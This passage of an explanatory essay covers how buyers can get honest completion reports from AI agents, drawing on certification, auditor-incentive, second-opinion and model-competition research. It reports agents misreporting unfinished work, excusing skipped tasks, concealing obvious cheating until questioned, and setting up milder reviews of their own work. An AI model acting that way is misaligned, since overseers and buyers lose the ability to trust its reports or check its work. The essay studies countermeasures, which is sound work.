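Exaggeration stops paying when keeping it up through these checks costs the agent more than it gains. The proposal is conceptual, so there are no measurements of that cost in practice. Mittal also acknowledges that a tester and a seller could collude for a while, that a tester could choose favourable tests, and that some skills are too expensive to test again. In those cases, the buyer again has to trust the tester.

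The expiry rule matters for false completion reports because AI companies replace their models every few months, and a certificate for Fable 5 would be little evidence of how honestly Fable 5.2 reports. Even a current certificate gives only an average. An agent that reports honestly on 95 percent of tasks has an excellent record, but a buyer still can't tell whether a particular report is one of the other 5 percent.

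### Certificates that most buyers don't understand

Even an accurate certificate may not make quality profitable. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, two companies each choose between a less reliable AI model and a more reliable one. The more reliable model is slower and costs more to develop and run. Its maker can buy an accurate certificate, but only some users understand it. The others notice only price and speed.

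Let *v* be the value of the extra reliability to each user, *λ* the share of users who understand the certificate, *ℓ* the cost to users of slower answers, and *c* the extra cost of serving each user. It follows from the model's profit formulas that if a rival offers the unreliable model, a company can gain from offering the reliable one only if

*λv* > *ℓ* + *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* = 10, *ℓ* = 1 and *c* = 2. Each user who gets the reliable model produces a real gain of 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. But the company loses money by offering that model if fewer than 30 percent of users understand the certificate, and the development cost and the price of the certificate raise that threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the worst case a "quality trap", where both companies sell the unreliable model although everyone together would be better off if one of them did not.

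A standard certificate that is easy to compare, unlike the system cards described earlier, helps more users understand how reliable a model is. Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell, so it can work even if no user understands reliability. Minimum standards ban the unreliable model altogether, even for jobs where users would sensibly accept more errors for a lower price.

The model leaves out repeat purchases, so it may understate what users learn from experience. It may also overstate how well certificates work, because it assumes they are always true.

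### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how to make audit reports more truthful in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it.

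For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors in this group reported far more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

This is some of the best evidence that changing who selects and pays a checker can make reports more honest. The auditors no longer lost business by reporting bad news, so they could report more honestly without becoming better people or learning new skills. Emissions inspectors in Fresno and New York did risk losing business, because their customers could choose a more lenient garage.

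A similar arrangement for AI agents might have companies pay into a common fund, which would assign an outside tester to each new model and repeat some of the tests. Each company now decides which of its own results to publish. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The auditors also measured physical quantities that a second technician could re-measure. A judgement that an agent's research was thorough would be much harder to re-check. And the state could punish the plants, whereas an AI company would need some other reason to join.

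### Second opinions

Buyers can also ask another expert. *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that sellers in a laboratory market overtreated less often when buyers could pay for a second opinion. In the field, however, *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) found no improvement in repairs or prices, as with the German repair shops described earlier.

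A buyer can get a second opinion on an agent's work after the job instead of before it, by giving a second agent the original request, the finished work and the log, and asking whether the completion report is true. This costs less than sending a laptop to another shop, and the buyer need not tell the first company. If the second agent catches half of the false reports the buyer would miss, a detection probability of 0.2 rises to 0.6, above the 0.5625 needed for honesty to pay without a penalty.

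Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the false reports will together catch 75 percent, but if both miss the same ones, they will catch only 50 percent. Mittal warns that agents with similar training data and instructions tend to fail on the same inputs, so even a large majority of them can be confidently wrong.

### Competition between models with different biases

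Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when a user can get good advice from several models even though none of them fully shares the user's interests. Their condition is that the user's interests lie in the *convex hull* of the models' interests, meaning that some weighted average of the models' interests ranks the options as the user does, with the same differences in value between them.

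Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 8. Each model cares about the patient but adds 4 for its sponsor's drug:

| Option | Value to the patient | Model sponsored by A's maker | Model sponsored by B's maker | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
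| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| No drug | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the doctor can choose only between the two drugs, the biases cancel. The average is 2 too high for both drugs, so the difference between them is right and the condition holds. The condition fails once the doctor can also choose no drug, which is the best option for this patient. Both models are biased towards prescribing something, and no weighted average of them can remove a bias they share.

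When the condition holds, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. They prove versions of this result for a user who talks to every model and draws the right conclusions, for one who makes some mistakes, and for one who tries all the models and then picks the best, as a business might before signing a contract.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also tests whether the condition is realistic. In one experiment, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and its answers stood in for the user's. Rewording the model's instructions produced 100 slightly different versions, and a weighted combination of them matched the original much better than any single version did. The same was true for film ratings and for opinion surveys answered by real people. In simulated markets, competition reliably helped users when the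 condition held, but according to the paper's conference summary, it did not always help when the condition failed.

Consulting several agents probably doesn't protect a user from false completion reports. If every company's training rewards agents for seeming to finish, then every agent leans towards saying that the work is done, and the user gets the same bias from each one. On OverclaimBench, all twelve models gave misleading reports about most of their unfinished reviews. Consulting several models would help more with questions where their errors differ, such as which of two designs is better.

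The results also assume that users know how each model behaves, or can find out during a trial. A buyer of a credence good cannot easily find this out, because work that only looks finished does as well in a trial as work that is finished. The results may also require companies to treat each user differently. A related study, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, finds that if every company has to offer all users the same model, there can be equilibria where users learn nothing useful from the models, even though a version of the condition holds.

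A buyer can deliberately give a reviewer a different incentive from the agent's by paying it to find gaps. The agent is inclined to report the work as finished and the reviewer to report it as unfinished, so the truth is more likely to lie between their reports. Because this arrangement also gives the reviewer a reason to invent problems, the buyer should pay only for gaps that the reviewer can prove from the log.

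### How reliable AI reviewers are

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research suggests why the AI reviewers described earlier sometimes accepted false claims of success. The agents doing the work were good at making excuses. They called skipped work a known limitation, left it for "future work", or blamed time limits that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted these excuses.

In one case, several agents had worked on the same problem in parallel, and Greenblatt asked another agent to compare and combine their results. One approach got its high score by obvious cheating. The combining agent knew this but admitted it only when Greenblatt asked. Greenblatt wasted time improving the combined version.

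Who sets up the review can make a large difference. Working agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt asked them to look for a particular kind of cheating and told them not to trust existing descriptions of the work. It also helped to have a separate agent check what was missing and then to assign the missing part to a new worker.

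Greenblatt's reviewers were usually copies of the model that had done the work. A rival company's model might be harder to persuade, though nobody seems to have measured this for completion reports. Until someone does, the buyer should choose the reviewer, give it the request and the log before the agent's summary, and ask it to list what the agent did not do.
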